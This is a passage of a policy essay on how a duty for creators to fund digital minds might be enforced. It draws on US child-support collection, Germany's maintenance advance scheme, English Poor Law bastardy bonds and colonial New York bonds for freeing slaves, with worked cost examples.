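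A 65% collection rate is respectable, but it is that high partly because states consider parents' incomes when they set orders. Agencies would collect a much smaller share of what creators owed if the amount were set without regard to their incomes.

*Assessing Child Support Arrears in Nine Large States and the Nation* (Sorensen, Sousa and Schaner, Urban Institute, 2007) is still the best account of who owes the arrears. It matched agency records from 2003 and 2004 to six quarters of wage and unemployment insurance data. Of the parents under orders, 11% owed more than $30,000 each and together held 54% of the debt. Another 57% owed $5,000 or less, including 15% who owed nothing.

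Parents who reported no income, or no more than $10,000 a year, owed about 70% of the debt. Some of them may have worked for cash, which the wage records would have missed, and some of the biggest debtors were no doubt rich people hiding their money. Sorensen and colleagues estimated that agencies in seven of the states would collect only 40% of the arrears over ten years. They thought arrears had grown mainly because many states had begun to charge interest.

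The national total rose from $105.4 billion in September 2006 to $115.7 billion in fiscal 2024, but prices rose by more than half over the same period, so the debt shrank considerably in real terms. Agencies have typically collected about 7% of the debt each year since 2002. They collected 6% in 2024, so old debts seem no easier to collect now.

Interest would increase a debt the creator already had no hope of repaying. On a shortfall of $14.7 million, a rate of 0.25% would add more each year than the $36,000 an agency could take from the creator's wages.

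### Effects on work and births

A parent who loses 60% of each extra dollar to an old debt has less reason to earn it, at least where an employer will report it. This effect is hard to measure because unemployment also causes debt. *Discouraging Disadvantaged Fathers' Employment* (Cancian, Heinrich and Chung, 2013) separates the two effects using differences in what Wisconsin charged some unmarried fathers for childbirth costs that Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poor people, had paid. The researchers treated these differences as unrelated to how much a father would otherwise have worked, so they could use them to estimate the effect of starting with a larger debt.

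They found that larger debts substantially reduced fathers' formal employment and their support payments, and that the effect depended on the fathers' earnings before the birth. Formal employment includes only jobs that employers report, so some of the men may have moved to unreported jobs rather than stopped working. In either case, the family loses the support that was deducted from the father's paychecks.

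A creator could react in the same way. Suppose someone with after-tax earnings of $60,000 cut their reported earnings to $25,000. A 60% deduction would then yield $15,000, the same as a 25% deduction from the original pay. Many creators would probably keep working anyway, especially if they had careers to protect. But the creator of 1,000 minds could never pay off $14.7 million, while fathers in Wisconsin could at least hope to pay off a hospital bill.

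Enforcement can also affect who has children. In *The Impact of Child Support Enforcement on Fertility, Parental Investments, and Child Well-Being*, Aizer and McLanahan (2006) used differences in how strictly states enforced support and found that stricter enforcement led men to have fewer children outside marriage. The men who did become fathers tended to have children with women who were more educated and more inclined to invest in those children. Some of the change may have had other causes if states were tightening other welfare rules at the same time, but the direction makes sense because people who expect to pay for a child have a reason to think harder about having one.

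This is encouraging for an endowment duty, because creators are probably more calculating than would-be parents, particularly when they are companies. The effect would weaken once a creator was too deep in debt for another mind to matter. After a court had taken all of a creator's assets and the legal maximum from their wages, starting another mind would add nothing to what the creator actually paid. (The economist Steven Shavell has proposed remedies for judgment-proof people that apply before they do any harm.)

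### When the family is on welfare

Families on cash welfare don't get all the support that agencies collect for them. As Lerman and Sorensen recount, the 1975 law made these families assign their right to support to the government as a condition of receiving benefits. State and federal governments can keep the money until they have recovered what they paid the family.

In 1984 Congress required that families receive the first $50 collected each month, but it abolished the rule in 1996. A 2005 law lets states pass on up to $100 a month for one child, or $200 for two or more, without owing the federal government its share. As of May 2023, 26 states passed on at least some of the money and 24 passed on none. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Some States Make Strides to Direct More Child Support to Families* criticises states that keep everything as revenue for taking money meant for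 some of the poorest families in the country.

After a family leaves welfare, it generally receives current support before the government recovers the benefits it paid earlier. Since most families in the programme have never been on cash welfare, 97% of collections in fiscal 2025 went to families. Several states have tried letting families on welfare keep more of the support, and parents often seem to have paid more as a result.

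If a government took over the upkeep of unendowed minds, it would face the same choice between putting the creator's payments towards the minds' running costs and keeping them to cover past spending. In the first year it would spend $2 million on the 1,000 minds and could recover at most $36,000, or 1.8%, from the creator's wages. Keeping that money would hardly help the treasury, whereas spending it on the minds would give a creator who cared about them a reason to pay. The government would still have to find the other $1.96 million. US agencies ordinarily pass on support only after collecting it, while German agencies can pay a child first and pursue the parent later.

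### Parents in other countries

A child-support order from one US state is valid in the others, and the 2007 Hague Convention on child support provides something similar between member countries. Each member has a central authority that accepts requests from the others and helps find the parent who owes support. A member's courts can refuse to recognise a foreign order on certain grounds, such as fraud or lack of notice, but they can't reconsider whether the original court decided correctly. Once they recognise the order, local officials collect the money using their own country's enforcement methods. Applicants seeking support for a child under 21 can usually get free legal help.

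The convention is in force between the United States and the members of the European Union and 23 other countries. US law also lets states intercept a parent's federal tax refund at the request of a treaty partner. A parent who moves to a country outside the treaty is harder to reach, although the passport rules may help if the parent is American. If the government revokes the passport of someone who is abroad, it may issue a limited one for direct return to the United States.

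The child-support convention would not apply to digital minds, because it covers support for children and certain other relatives. Governments would need a new agreement, and they would first have to agree on which systems are digital minds and what creators owe them. China, which Caviola and Saad's respondents expected to be a main producer of digital minds, had not joined even the child-support convention by 2025. A company can also avoid an endowment duty by renting servers in a country without one, whereas parents rarely choose where to have a baby to avoid supporting it.

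### The creator of 1,000 minds

Suppose Congress gave an agency all these powers over the creator in the earlier example, who has $60,000 a year in disposable earnings, $2 million in assets and 1,000 minds that each cost $2,000 a year to run. If the creator has no other family to support, the agency could take 60% of the earnings, or $36,000 a year, which would run only 18 of the minds. The other legal limits give similar results.

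| Limit on garnishment | Yearly amount | Minds it runs in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (ordinary debt) | $15,000 | 7 |
| 50% (support, with another family) | $30,000 | 15 |
| 55% (the same, twelve weeks behind) | $33,000 | 16 |
| 60% (support, no other family) | $36,000 | 18 |
| 65% (the same, twelve weeks behind) | $39,000 | 19 |

Seizing the creator's assets would do more. The $2 million would endow 20 minds at constant costs, or about 120 if costs fell by 10% a year.

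The 18 minds that the wages support have no such security, because the deductions stop when the creator retires, dies or loses the job. Thirty years of payments at $36,000 a year are worth about $806,000 today at a 2% return. That would endow only eight minds if costs stayed constant, or 48 if they fell by 10% a year. If the creator worked for another 30 years, hid nothing and never missed a payment, the agency could secure the upkeep of 28 minds at constant costs or 168 at falling costs, but it would have to leave the creator without a home or savings.

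Falling costs would help minds that can wait in storage. By the fifth year the same $36,000 would run 27 at a time, but costs would have to fall for about 39 years before it could run all 1,000, and most creators would have retired by then. Bostrom and Shulman suggested spending 0.1% of the running budget on storage, or $2 a year for each mind. If that were enough, the agency could run 17 minds and store the other 983 for about $2,000. It could also let the minds take turns, with each running for about six days a year.

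Even these modest results depend on protections that a new debt wouldn't automatically have. Unlike most ordinary debts, child support survives bankruptcy. Unless Congress gave endowment debts the same status, the creator could file for bankruptcy and probably escape the $14.7 million that the assets didn't cover. The 60% limit also applies only to support. If the law treated the endowment as an ordinary debt, the wages would pay to run seven minds.

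### Companies, anonymous creators and copies

Wage withholding works because most people need a job and keep one Social Security number for life. A company has no wages to withhold, and although a court can order its bank or customers to hand over money, lenders with a claim on the company's property are usually paid first. The company can also close, and its owners can hire the same staff and rent the same chips through a new company. A directory that tracks debtors by number would then list only the old company, which has no money, with nothing to connect it to the new one.

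The other sanctions don't transfer well either. Nobody can jail a company or take away its passport. Regulators could ban it from selling its minds' work, but that might cut off the income that keeps them running, just as a parent whose driving licence is suspended can lose the job that pays the support. A ban on starting new minds would make more sense, because the existing ones could keep earning.

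Anonymous creators would probably be harder to trace than absent parents. In a typical child-support case, the parent who lives with the child knows who the other parent is and wants the agency to find them. A digital mind might not know who started it, and the law might not allow it to apply for help. The company that hosts it would notice the unpaid bill and might have a name on file, but switching off the machine is usually cheaper than searching for a customer who has disappeared.

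Copying also changes the cost of enforcing the duty. The programme's $7.0 billion budget works out at about $620 a case. *Structure Matters*, by Adams, McDonald and colleagues, reports that costs per case have been rising even as the number of cases falls. The federal government spent $436 a case in fiscal 2024, up from an inflation-adjusted $374 in 2015. If an agency opened a separate case for each of the 1,000 minds, it would spend $620,000 a year to collect $36,000. Opening one case for the creator and dividing the money among the minds would cost far less.

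If 1,000 people each copied one mind instead, the agency would have 1,000 separate cases. But most of those creators could afford $2,000 a year, and an agency that knew who they were could collect it from their wages. Child-support methods would therefore work well for ordinary people with one or two minds each, which is roughly the situation legislators designed them for.

### Making owners pay

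American courts rarely make shareholders pay a company's debts, even when the company never had enough money to meet them. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man sued after a taxi hit him in New York. The company that owned the taxi had only two cabs and carried the minimum insurance, $10,000 for each. William Carlton held shares in that company and nine others like it. The state's highest court held that this arrangement didn't by itself make him personally liable, though he might have been if he had treated the companies' money as his own. The court thought it was up to the legislature to act if the required insurance was too low.

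A developer who put ten minds in each of 100 companies could rely on the same reasoning. Unless a statute provided otherwise, the minds in a failed company would probably have no claim against the other 99 companies or the developer.

A parent company is easier to hold liable if it ran the operation itself. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a dispute over who should pay to clean up a polluted chemical plant, the Supreme Court held that a parent company is liable if it managed the plant's operations, particularly those involving pollution, but not merely because it owns the company that ran the plant. By similar reasoning, a parent company that decided to start the minds, or controlled the servers they ran on, would count as their creator even if a subsidiary had signed the contracts.

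The legal scholars Hansmann and Kraakman would go much further. In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), they argue that shareholders should pay for the harm a company does to outsiders, each in proportion to their shares. A bank can check a company's accounts before lending and refuse or charge more if they look weak, but someone the company injures never had that chance. A digital mind has even less choice, since it doesn't exist when its creator decides how much money to set aside.

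Under their rule, someone with 10% of the shares in a company that was $14.7 million short would owe $1.47 million. Someone with 0.01% would owe $1,470, and an agency might spend much of that on finding and billing them, particularly if they lived abroad. Small shareholders also had little say in whether the company started the minds. It seems better to pursue the owners who controlled that decision, and to recover dividends from any owner who took them while the minds were still unendowed. Recovering dividends would stop owners from draining a company's money just before it failed, and would never require anyone to repay more than they had received.

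Managers could be liable too. US tax law already makes people personally liable if they are responsible for handing over tax withheld from employees' wages and wilfully fail to do so. Congress could apply the same rule to executives who start minds without endowing them. Few executives could pay $16.7 million, but the risk of losing a house would give them good reason to check that the money was in the account before the first mind started running.

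## Advance maintenance in Germany, where the state pays first

If an absent parent in Germany pays nothing or pays irregularly, the state gives the child a monthly advance, called *Unterhaltsvorschuss*, and then tries to recover the money from the parent. A similar scheme could keep an unfunded digital mind running while officials look for its creator.

### From the application to the claim

The federal family ministry's guidelines for local offices, *Richtlinien zur Durchführung des Unterhaltsvorschussgesetzes* (2025), include the current text of the 1979 statute behind the scheme. A child under 12 qualifies if they live in Germany with a parent who is single, widowed, divorced or permanently separated, and get no regular maintenance from the other parent. Children aged 12 to 17 must also be off basic welfare, be able to leave it with the help of the advance, or live with a parent whose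 income is at least €600 a month. The scheme also covers a child whose other parent has died, if the orphan's benefits are smaller than the advance.

The parent living with the child applies in writing and must help identify and find the other parent. The office pays at the start of each month and backdates the first payment by one month at most. It pays the legal minimum maintenance for the child's age, less child benefit. Since January 2025, the advance has been €227 a month up to the age of five, €299 from six to eleven and €394 from twelve, according to the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Kommunalbericht 2025* (2025), a state audit. A child who received the advance from birth to 18 would get about €66,000 at these rates.

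When the office pays, the child's claim against the absent parent passes to the *Land* (one of Germany's 16 federal states), up to the amount of the advance. The child keeps any claim beyond that. The office can demand details of the parent's income from the parent, the employer, insurers and the tax office. If asking the parent hasn't worked, it can have the federal tax authority look up bank accounts. It can then sue for past and future months, and garnish wages much as American agencies do. For past months, it can generally claim only from when the parent learned of the application and the duty to repay the advance, or from when the parent received a demand for maintenance, if that was earlier.

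The child's money doesn't depend on any of this succeeding, as the Berliner Senat's *Unterhaltsvorschuss in Berlin* (2026) confirms. The arrangement resembles Vallentyne's account of what creators owe the public.

Most of these rules could carry over to digital minds. The state could pay a flat amount, enough to run a mind at some basic speed, so that the creator of a very expensive design couldn't pass the full cost on to taxpayers. If only the creator could apply, an abandoned mind would get nothing, so the law would need to accept applications from the host, a charity or the mind itself. The backdating rule would also need to change. Under the current rule, a host that ran a mind for six months before realising that its creator had gone would recover only one month's costs, which would encourage hosts to switch minds off sooner.

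### The 2017 extension

The advance used to stop at a child's twelfth birthday, or after 72 months if that came first. Since July 2017 it has continued until the child turns 18, with no limit on its duration, according to the Bundesfamilienministerium's *Neue Statistik zur Unterstützung Alleinerziehender durch das Unterhaltsvorschussgesetz (UVG)*. At the end of 2024 it supported 855,654 children, according to government figures in *Trotz Kritik* (2026), a statement by ISUV, an association that campaigns on maintenance and family law. That was about twice as many as in 2016.

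Spending rose from €861 million in 2016 to €3.27 billion in 2025, according to the Berliner Zeitung's *Neue Einkommensgrenze*. The extension explains most of the increase, though the monthly amounts have also gone up. The federal government pays 40% and the *Länder* pay 60%, which they can share with their municipalities. The federal government and the *Länder* divide any money recovered in the same proportions.

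A child leaves the scheme by age 18, but an obsolete digital mind might never leave. Suppose one creator defaulted on another 1,000 minds every year. At constant costs, the public would pay $2 million in the first year and $20 million in the tenth. If costs fell by 10% a year, the bill would peak at about $7.7 million in the ninth and tenth years and then decline, provided that the lower costs didn't lead creators to start more minds.

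Legislators can also change their minds about paying. The draft federal budget for 2027 cut the money for the advance from €1.31 billion to €914 million, and the family ministry planned to end payments at age 16 but dropped the plan after criticism. An unfunded digital mind may have no one like these children's parents to vote against such cuts.

### How much comes back

In 2024 the authorities recovered €545 million, or 17% of what they paid out, according to taz's *Unterhaltsvorschuss*. That was slightly lower than in the previous few years but in line with the average since 2018.

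Among the German *Länder*, Baden-Württemberg regularly has one of the highest recovery rates, yet it recovered only 20% in 2025, down from 26% in 2022. The Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg's *Unterhaltsvorschussgesetz* (2026) found that rates at the state's local offices ranged from 13% to 33%. Berlin recovered 15% in 2025, with district rates from 11% in Neukölln to 21% in Treptow-Köpenick.

These rates aren't directly comparable with the much higher 65% of current support that American agencies collect. The American programme includes parents who pay reliably through their employers, while a German child enters the advance scheme only because a parent isn't paying.

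Payments that no parent has to repay also lower the German recovery rate. If a parent can't afford to pay at the time, no claim passes to the *Land*, but the payment still counts as spending. Receipts also include money from old debts. For both reasons, the auditors in Baden-Württemberg recommend comparing each year's receipts with total outstanding claims. That ratio is also low nationally. Green legislators quoted in the Hessisches Familienministerium's *Unterhaltsvorschuss und Rückforderungen* (2025) put open claims at more than €5 billion at the end of 2023, so the €545 million recovered in 2024 was at most about 11% of them.

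The choice of denominator also affects comparisons with other countries. Sweden's social insurance agency also pays first, then charges the other parent an amount that depends on income. If it measured its success by the share of those charges it collected, it would report a higher rate than a German office dealing with the same parents, because it wouldn't count those too poor to owe anything. When a Berlin legislator asked in July 2026 what the city could learn from the Swedish and American systems, the Senate, the city's government, replied that it had no specific findings about either.

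### Parents who can't pay and parents who won't

The federal family ministry told taz that most of the money probably goes to children whose other parent earns too little to pay enough maintenance, often because that parent has several children to support. ISUV agrees, and its *Kinder sind keine Haushaltsposition* argues that the state is trying to collect income that doesn't exist, which tougher enforcement can't change. The auditors in Baden-Württemberg likewise say the differences between offices come mainly from local parents' economic and social circumstances, and warn against treating a low rate as proof of bad work.

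Berlin's offices closed 9,465 cases in 2025, and in 4,258 of them the city could not recover all the money it had a claim to. The districts blamed failed enforcement in 1,444 cases and an unknown address in 284, and they judged the parent legally unable to pay in 1,672. So untraceable parents accounted for only about 3% of closed cases. Failed enforcement is harder to interpret, because bailiffs may collect nothing whether a parent is poor or is rich and has hidden the money.

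The federal government has no national figures for 2024 or 2025 on how many non-paying parents local offices considered able to pay, according to United Networker's *Bundesregierung fehlen Daten zu säumigen Unterhaltszahlern*. Inability to pay is probably the larger cause, since the offices and the ministry consistently report it, but that is the judgment of the people responsible for collecting the money. The Social Democrats (SPD), one of the governing parties, suspect that some parents qualify as unable to pay too easily. They want to redesign the limits on garnishment, hire more staff to pursue debts and give the state much longer than three years to claim them (SPD, 2026).

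A scheme for digital minds should record from the start why each creator has not paid. Without that record, legislators wouldn't know whether to spend more on investigators or to stop insolvent creators from starting minds.

### Who gains from not paying or not collecting

A parent who can pay has some reason to let the state pay instead. For a 12-year-old child, six years of advances come to about €28,000, which the parent keeps if the office never recovers it. Parents who cooperate can also cheat together. The father might pay the mother €200 a month in cash while she applies for the €394 advance, which leaves both of them better off. If officials find out, the statute requires them to deduct any maintenance the child receives and makes a parent who lied on the application repay the money.

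Creators could do the same on a larger scale. A developer might stop paying a hosting company it owned, and the host could then apply for public money to keep the minds running. The state could refuse to pay hosts connected to the creator, or require those hosts to run the minds at cost until the state had moved the minds elsewhere.

How often German parents behave like this is unclear. In Berlin, the number of children receiving the advance fell from 49,152 in 2021 to 47,344 in 2025, even though the city recovered less than 16% of what it paid out in each of those years. Weak collection evidently didn't cause a surge in new defaults there, although other factors, such as the number of separated families, may also have changed.

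An office can lose money by collecting a debt even when the public as a whole gains. Suppose an official can recover €1,000 from a poor debtor with €700 worth of work. The public gains €300, but €400 of the receipts goes to the federal government, so the *Land* and the municipality together receive €600 for work that cost them €700. Saxony gives its districts a stronger incentive to collect. They pay 30% of the advances but keep the entire 60% of receipts that doesn't go to the federal government, according to the Sächsischer Rechnungshof (2025), the state's audit office. Even so, a Saxon district would lose €100 on this debtor.

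The statute requires the *Länder* to enforce their claims fully and on time, which should rule out such calculations. But offices in Baden-Württemberg regularly put off cases in which the parent lives abroad, because these take longer and the offices are short of staff. About 8% of the parents who owe maintenance there live abroad. The auditors recommend handing cases with a parent abroad to specialised offices. Berlin's Senate supports a broader proposal to have one central body in each *Land* recover money for all social benefits.

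An office can also save itself work by deciding that a parent can't pay, since there is then no debt to collect. This would slightly improve its score on the auditors' preferred measure, because the same receipts look better against fewer claims. The temptation would be stronger with digital minds, because one insolvent creator could have made thousands of them, and an official could close all their cases with one signature.

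### The reform of 2026

On 18 November 2026 the German cabinet approved a bill to change the scheme and sent it to parliament, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Kabinett* (2026) reported. From 2029, a single parent with one eligible child would lose the advance if their taxable income exceeded €40,000 a year. The limit would rise by €10,000 for each further child.

The bill would also put more pressure on parents who owe maintenance, mostly to make them disclose their finances. According to *Wer Unterhalt nicht zahlt soll ein Fahrverbot bekommen*, an article on a German benefits-advice site, the maximum fine for withholding information would double to €2,000. Officials could ban a parent from driving for up to three months, but only if the parent had already been fined for deliberately withholding information and did it again within two years, not simply for failing to pay. Creditors collecting maintenance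 could take more of a parent's Christmas bonus.

These measures suit a system that can't tell who is able to pay. The bill would also normally limit the advance to children whose other parent has been identified, whereas today a child can receive it when the father is unknown, provided that the mother cooperates. Applying the bill's rule to digital minds would be dangerous because it would deny support to minds with anonymous creators, and those minds would have nobody else to turn to. The rule might discourage creators from hiding their names, but only those who cared what happened to the minds.

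### Recourse against the creator of 1,000 minds

A government that took over the 1,000 minds from the earlier example could recover only 1.8% of its first-year spending from the creator's wages. Germany recovers nearly ten times that share from parents, mainly because each child costs only a few thousand euros a year and few parents have more than a handful of children. The share a government could recover from creators would depend on how many minds each one started.

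| Minds started by one creator | First-year upkeep | Recovered from wages | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | $2,000 | 100% |
| 18 | $36,000 | $36,000 | 100% |
| 100 | $200,000 | $36,000 | 18% |
| 1,000 | $2 million | $36,000 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | $20 million | $36,000 | 0.18% |

One large default can greatly lower the overall recovery rate. Suppose 1,000 people each abandoned one mind and the creator in the example abandoned 1,000. The government would pay for 2,000 minds and recover about 51% of the cost, even though it collected in full from every creator but one.

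Taking the creator's assets as well as 30 years of deductions from wages would recover a total worth about $2.8 million today. If running costs fell by 10% a year, that would cover 17% of the cost of supporting the minds indefinitely, which happens to match the German rate, and taxpayers would pay the rest.

Recourse can still deter creators who have money. Suppose the same person starts only two minds, which would cost about $33,000 to endow. If the state always recovers its spending with interest, the creator gains nothing by defaulting. If it catches only half of those who default, it has to charge them double, about $67,000, to remove the expected gain, and this creator can afford that.

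The threat of a penalty wouldn't deter a creator of 100 minds who had an even chance of escaping it. Endowing the minds would cost $1.67 million, so the state would have to charge $3.3 million, but it could collect at most $2.8 million. The creator would therefore expect to lose $1.4 million by defaulting, which is less than the cost of endowing the minds. Raising the penalty wouldn't help, so the state would have to make escape less likely, for instance by requiring hosts to verify and register a creator's identity before running a mind.

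The government should also record the full debt, even if it can't hope to collect it soon. Germany's rule that a parent who can't pay owes nothing is humane, since few parents choose to be poor and a debt they can't pay might discourage them from working. But the creator of 1,000 minds became unable to pay by starting too many of them. Under the German rule, someone living on the same wages with no assets would owe $36,000 a year whether they had started 18 minds or 1,000, so each mind after the eighteenth would add nothing to their debt.

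A recorded debt would let the state collect if the creator later inherited money or sold a successful company, as long as the claim hadn't expired. It would also give regulators grounds to stop the creator from starting more minds. The record should distinguish someone who never funded the minds from someone who paid the required endowment and lost it to an unexpected rise in rents, because only the first has shown they can't be trusted with another mind.

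## Bonds to keep newborn children and freed slaves off poor relief

German offices usually seek money from the absent parent after they have started paying the child. English parishes tried to bind the father to support the child around the time of the birth, and colonies such as New York and Jamaica demanded security from owners who wanted to free a slave. The authorities mostly worried that a child or freed slave without support would end up on poor relief.

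### The father's bond

Under the Old Poor Law, which lasted until 1834, each English parish supported its own poor from a local property tax. *Accounting for illegitimacy*, a study of the Sussex village of East Hoathly in the 1750s, describes what happened when an unmarried woman became pregnant. She named the father before a magistrate. He could then sign a bond, a civil contract to cover the parish's costs as they arose, including a weekly sum for the child. If he had the money, he could instead pay a lump sum for the parish's expected costs, including the child's apprenticeship. Otherwise magistrates could order him to pay weekly and jail him for three months if he didn't.

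The weekly sum was typically between 1s 6d and 2s 6d in the early nineteenth century, according to the historian Thomas Nutt in *The Child Support Agency and the Old Poor Law*. (A pound was 20 shillings, and a shilling was 12 pence.) Shortly before then, a farm labourer earned about 10s a week. The mother was entitled to the money, usually until the child turned seven, and the parish made up whatever the father didn't pay.

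Mothers couldn't always count on these payments. In 1752 Peter Adams, a married man with nine children, signed a bond to pay East Hoathly 18 pence a week for his daughter with Ann Cain. He paid for four years, then only irregularly. The parish overseer, Thomas Turner, found that the bond had superseded the magistrates' order, so he could recover the money only by suing at common law. Turner, who drank with Adams and lent him money, gave him more time instead. Adams settled in July 1758, paying £8 15s 6d for the arrears and the rest of the girl's first seven years. By then Turner had stopped the mother's allowance, and he complained in his diary that she and her new husband were "continually harassing me for the money".

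### What parishes recovered, and the reform of 1834

Nutt used a government survey from the early 1830s to work out how much parishes got back from fathers. Parishes recovered 84% of what they spent on unmarried mothers in West Yorkshire, 53% in Cambridgeshire and 34% in Essex. Individual parishes recovered anywhere from almost nothing to 100%.

Germany's 17% is much lower than these figures, but the English and American figures include fathers who paid regularly. Nutt thinks West Yorkshire did well partly because industrial wages were higher and steadier than farm wages, and partly because its parishes asked for less each week. The parishes' determination also mattered, since some in Essex recovered most of their money too. One parish told a House of Lords committee in 1831 that it would follow fathers "from one end of the kingdom to another".

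According to *The 1832 Royal Commission*, a short history of the inquiry, the commission whose report led to the 1834 reform instead thought that relief for illegitimate children encouraged immorality. The commissioners directed this moral-hazard argument at the mothers. They called all punishment of the supposed father useless and wanted to abolish his liability. Nutt (2010), in *Illegitimacy, paternal financial responsibility, and the 1834 Poor Law Commission Report*, argues that they misrepresented how the old law worked, although their own survey showed that parishes could make fathers pay. He traces their proposals to Thomas Malthus, the economist who thought poor relief led the poor to have more children than they could support. *Bastardy*, a page on a workhouse-history website, still repeats the belief that fathers hardly ever repaid the parish.

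Parliament kept fathers liable but made them much harder to pursue, which left more of the cost with mothers. The change was so unpopular that within ten years Parliament gave mothers their own right to sue, while forbidding parishes to get involved. Many mothers couldn't afford to go to court and turned to the parish for relief, and the parish had no way to recover the money. By 1868 the government had accepted that this didn't work, and parishes could pursue fathers again. An unfunded digital mind with a right to sue its creator but no money for a lawyer would have the same problem as those mothers.

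### Moving the birth to another parish

An illegitimate child traditionally had a claim to poor relief from the parish where it was born, so a parish could save years of payments by moving the mother across its boundary before she gave birth. After 1744 many officials treated the mother's parish as responsible instead, though the statute applied that rule only to the children of vagrants. A parish that was not the mother's own still had reason to remove her before the birth, to avoid paying for it.

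Officials in Laughton, the parish next to East Hoathly, had been giving Ann Durrant a shilling or two a week. In February 1757 she was heavily pregnant, and they almost certainly knew that the father, George Hyland, couldn't support a child. A magistrate decided that she belonged to East Hoathly, and the officials took her there the same day.

East Hoathly responded by paying Hyland to marry her. A wife belonged to her husband's parish, and Hyland's was Laughton. He changed his mind repeatedly and bargained his price up to £6 10s, five stone of beef, a ring and a wedding breakfast. With legal fees, travel and plenty of drink, the marriage cost East Hoathly at least £11 15s 7d, nearly a tenth of its poor-relief budget for the year. Seven years at 18 pence a week would have cost £27 6s, so the parish saved money if Hyland would otherwise have paid nothing. The day after the wedding, Turner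 went to get the order that sent the couple to Laughton, where they had nine children baptised over the next twenty years.

None of this produced any more money for children. The two parishes spent their effort on making the other one pay.

Digital minds would be far easier to move than Ann Durrant. A country that had to support every unfunded mind found on its servers would have a reason to move suspected minds abroad before anyone assessed them. The duty to pay should therefore stay with the creator, wherever the mind is running when someone recognises it.

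### Security for freeing a slave

A slave owner could save money by freeing a slave who had become too old or ill to work. To prevent this, most towns in colonial New York required the approval of the officials in charge of poor relief, and some demanded a bond, according to *History of Negro Slavery in New York* (2015).

The colony's assembly went much further in an act passed in December 1712, eight months after a slave revolt in New York City in which nine colonists died. Governor Robert Hunter expected his superiors in London to find the act too severe, but told them that "nothing less could please the people", according to CUNY Academic Commons' *Letters of 1712 Slave Revolt* (2021). In the act, the assembly described freed black people as idle and often a financial burden on the place where they lived. It also barred those freed in future from owning houses or land, which must have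 made it harder for them to support themselves.

Anyone who freed a slave had to post a £200 bond guaranteeing that the freed person would receive £20 a year for life. *Chapter Ten* (2007), part of a doctoral thesis on slavery in New York, lists the sale of a man named Obed for £60 in 1718. The bond was more than three times his price, and the annuity payments would have exceeded his price after three years. If the freed person lived another 20 years, the annuity would have been worth about £250 at the start, assuming a 5% return.

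George Norton, a butcher, left a will in 1715 that freed his slave Sam and gave him £30 and another slave, Robin. Norton's executor refused to post the bond. Sam stayed a slave, never got the £30, and had to clothe and support Robin when Robin was ill.

In 1717 the assembly dropped the annuity, because slaves with almost no hope of freedom had less reason to work well. Owners still had to post the £200 bond, but it now guaranteed only that they would maintain the freed person if he or she became a public charge. When John Wright's executors freed a man named Cambridge in 1769, two men bound themselves for £200 to indemnify the government, and they would have owed money only if Cambridge had needed relief.

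The rule applied to rescuers as well as to owners who wanted to be rid of a slave. John Fortune, a free black cooper, bought a woman named Maria and her son Robin for £40. Maria became his wife, and he formally freed them both in 1724. The law required £400 in bonds, ten times what he had paid for them.

New York largely replaced the bond in 1785. An owner could free a slave aged 21 to 50 without security if the overseers of the poor certified that the person could earn a living. After that, the town bore the risk of having to support the person. Owners still had to post a bond for slaves over 50 until 1801, when the state dropped the requirement but kept owners liable for their support. *Transition to Freedom* (2007), a later chapter of the thesis, describes the inspections. A man named Quamino recalled that his owner had coached him beforehand, and that he told the officials he felt "very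 well in my limbs". New Jersey had required owners to provide annual support since 1714. It also adopted a certificate in 1786, but only for slaves aged 21 to 35, according to New Jersey Digital Legal Library's *The Law of Slavery in New Jersey*.

### Whether the bond kept people enslaved

*Chapter Ten* concludes that the bond kept manumissions (the legal term for freeing slaves) rare for most of the century, but the numbers are less clear. In a sample of wills and deeds from New York's six southern counties, owners freed about one slave every two years from 1669 to 1712, before there was any bond, and about three a year from then until 1785. There were more slaves to free in the later period, and fewer early records survive. Norton is the only person known to have tried to free a slave by will during the five years of the harshest rule, but at the earlier rate the sample would have contained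 only two or three cases in that time.

The change after 1785 is stronger evidence. Owners in the sample freed 27 slaves by deed between 1717 and 1785, and another 313 by the end of 1799. Manumissions by will stayed at seven to eight a year, perhaps because owners no longer needed to wait until their estates could cover the bond. But the Revolution had also made slavery harder to defend, and the New York Manumission Society began campaigning in the same year as the reform. The number of deeds didn't rise sharply until the late 1790s, which suggests that opinion mattered at least as much as the bond.

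Some owners ignored the rule. Quakers in Westbury, on Long Island, freed 95 slaves in 1776 and 1777 after their church threatened to expel members who kept slaves. Quakers often didn't post the bonds, and the people they freed had doubtful legal status until the legislature validated the manumissions in 1798.

The restrictions on freeing old slaves seem to have worked. In 1820, 82% of black people over 45 in the six counties were free, compared with 89% of those aged 26 to 45. *Transition to Freedom* credits the law with preventing owners from discarding old slaves, but adds that many owners freed slaves just before they reached the age limit.

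### When the money falls due

New York slave owners could avoid posting a bond by never freeing anyone, so the burden fell mostly on people who wanted to do the right thing or who had bought a relative in order to free them. An English father had no such choice, because he became liable by fathering a child, and the mother's oath could start the case against his will.

This suggests that requiring security at creation will discourage people from creating dependants they can't support, but requiring it at recognition will discourage them from recognising the dependants they already have. The English cases don't prove the first effect. Illegitimacy rose throughout the eighteenth century despite the bonds, until about a quarter of first births were outside marriage, though people were also marrying younger. Parishes also asked for the bond only once a woman was pregnant, too late to affect that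 conception. There is better support in the American evidence that stricter child-support enforcement reduced births outside marriage. A regulator could also require money before a digital mind starts running, which no parish could do with a child.

Suppose a creator plans 1,000 digital minds that each need an endowment of $16,700. If the money is due before the minds start running, the creator has to raise $16.7 million, start fewer minds, move to a country without the rule, or claim that the systems aren't minds. If the money is due only when an authority recognises the systems as minds, the creator can start all 1,000 at once and sell their work. A creator who puts the chance of recognition at one in ten will treat the duty as costing $1,670 a mind.

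The creator can then lower that chance by refusing researchers access, training the systems to deny having any experiences, or erasing the ones most likely to pass a test. A careful developer who investigated and reported that its systems were probably minds would have to pay costs that a competitor who never investigated would avoid. If the duty fell on whoever sought recognition, as it did in New York, a charity that rescued an abandoned mind would have to pay, as John Fortune did.

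Even when payment is due at creation, a creator can still save $16,700 per system by denying that it is a mind. A regulator could reduce this temptation by requiring a deposit for every system above some level of capability and refunding it if independent assessors found that the system wasn't a mind. Creators would then gain nothing by avoiding the assessment, but they would still want a negative result, so they shouldn't choose the assessors. However, a firm running 1,000 copies of ordinary software might have $16.7 million tied up until the assessors finished.

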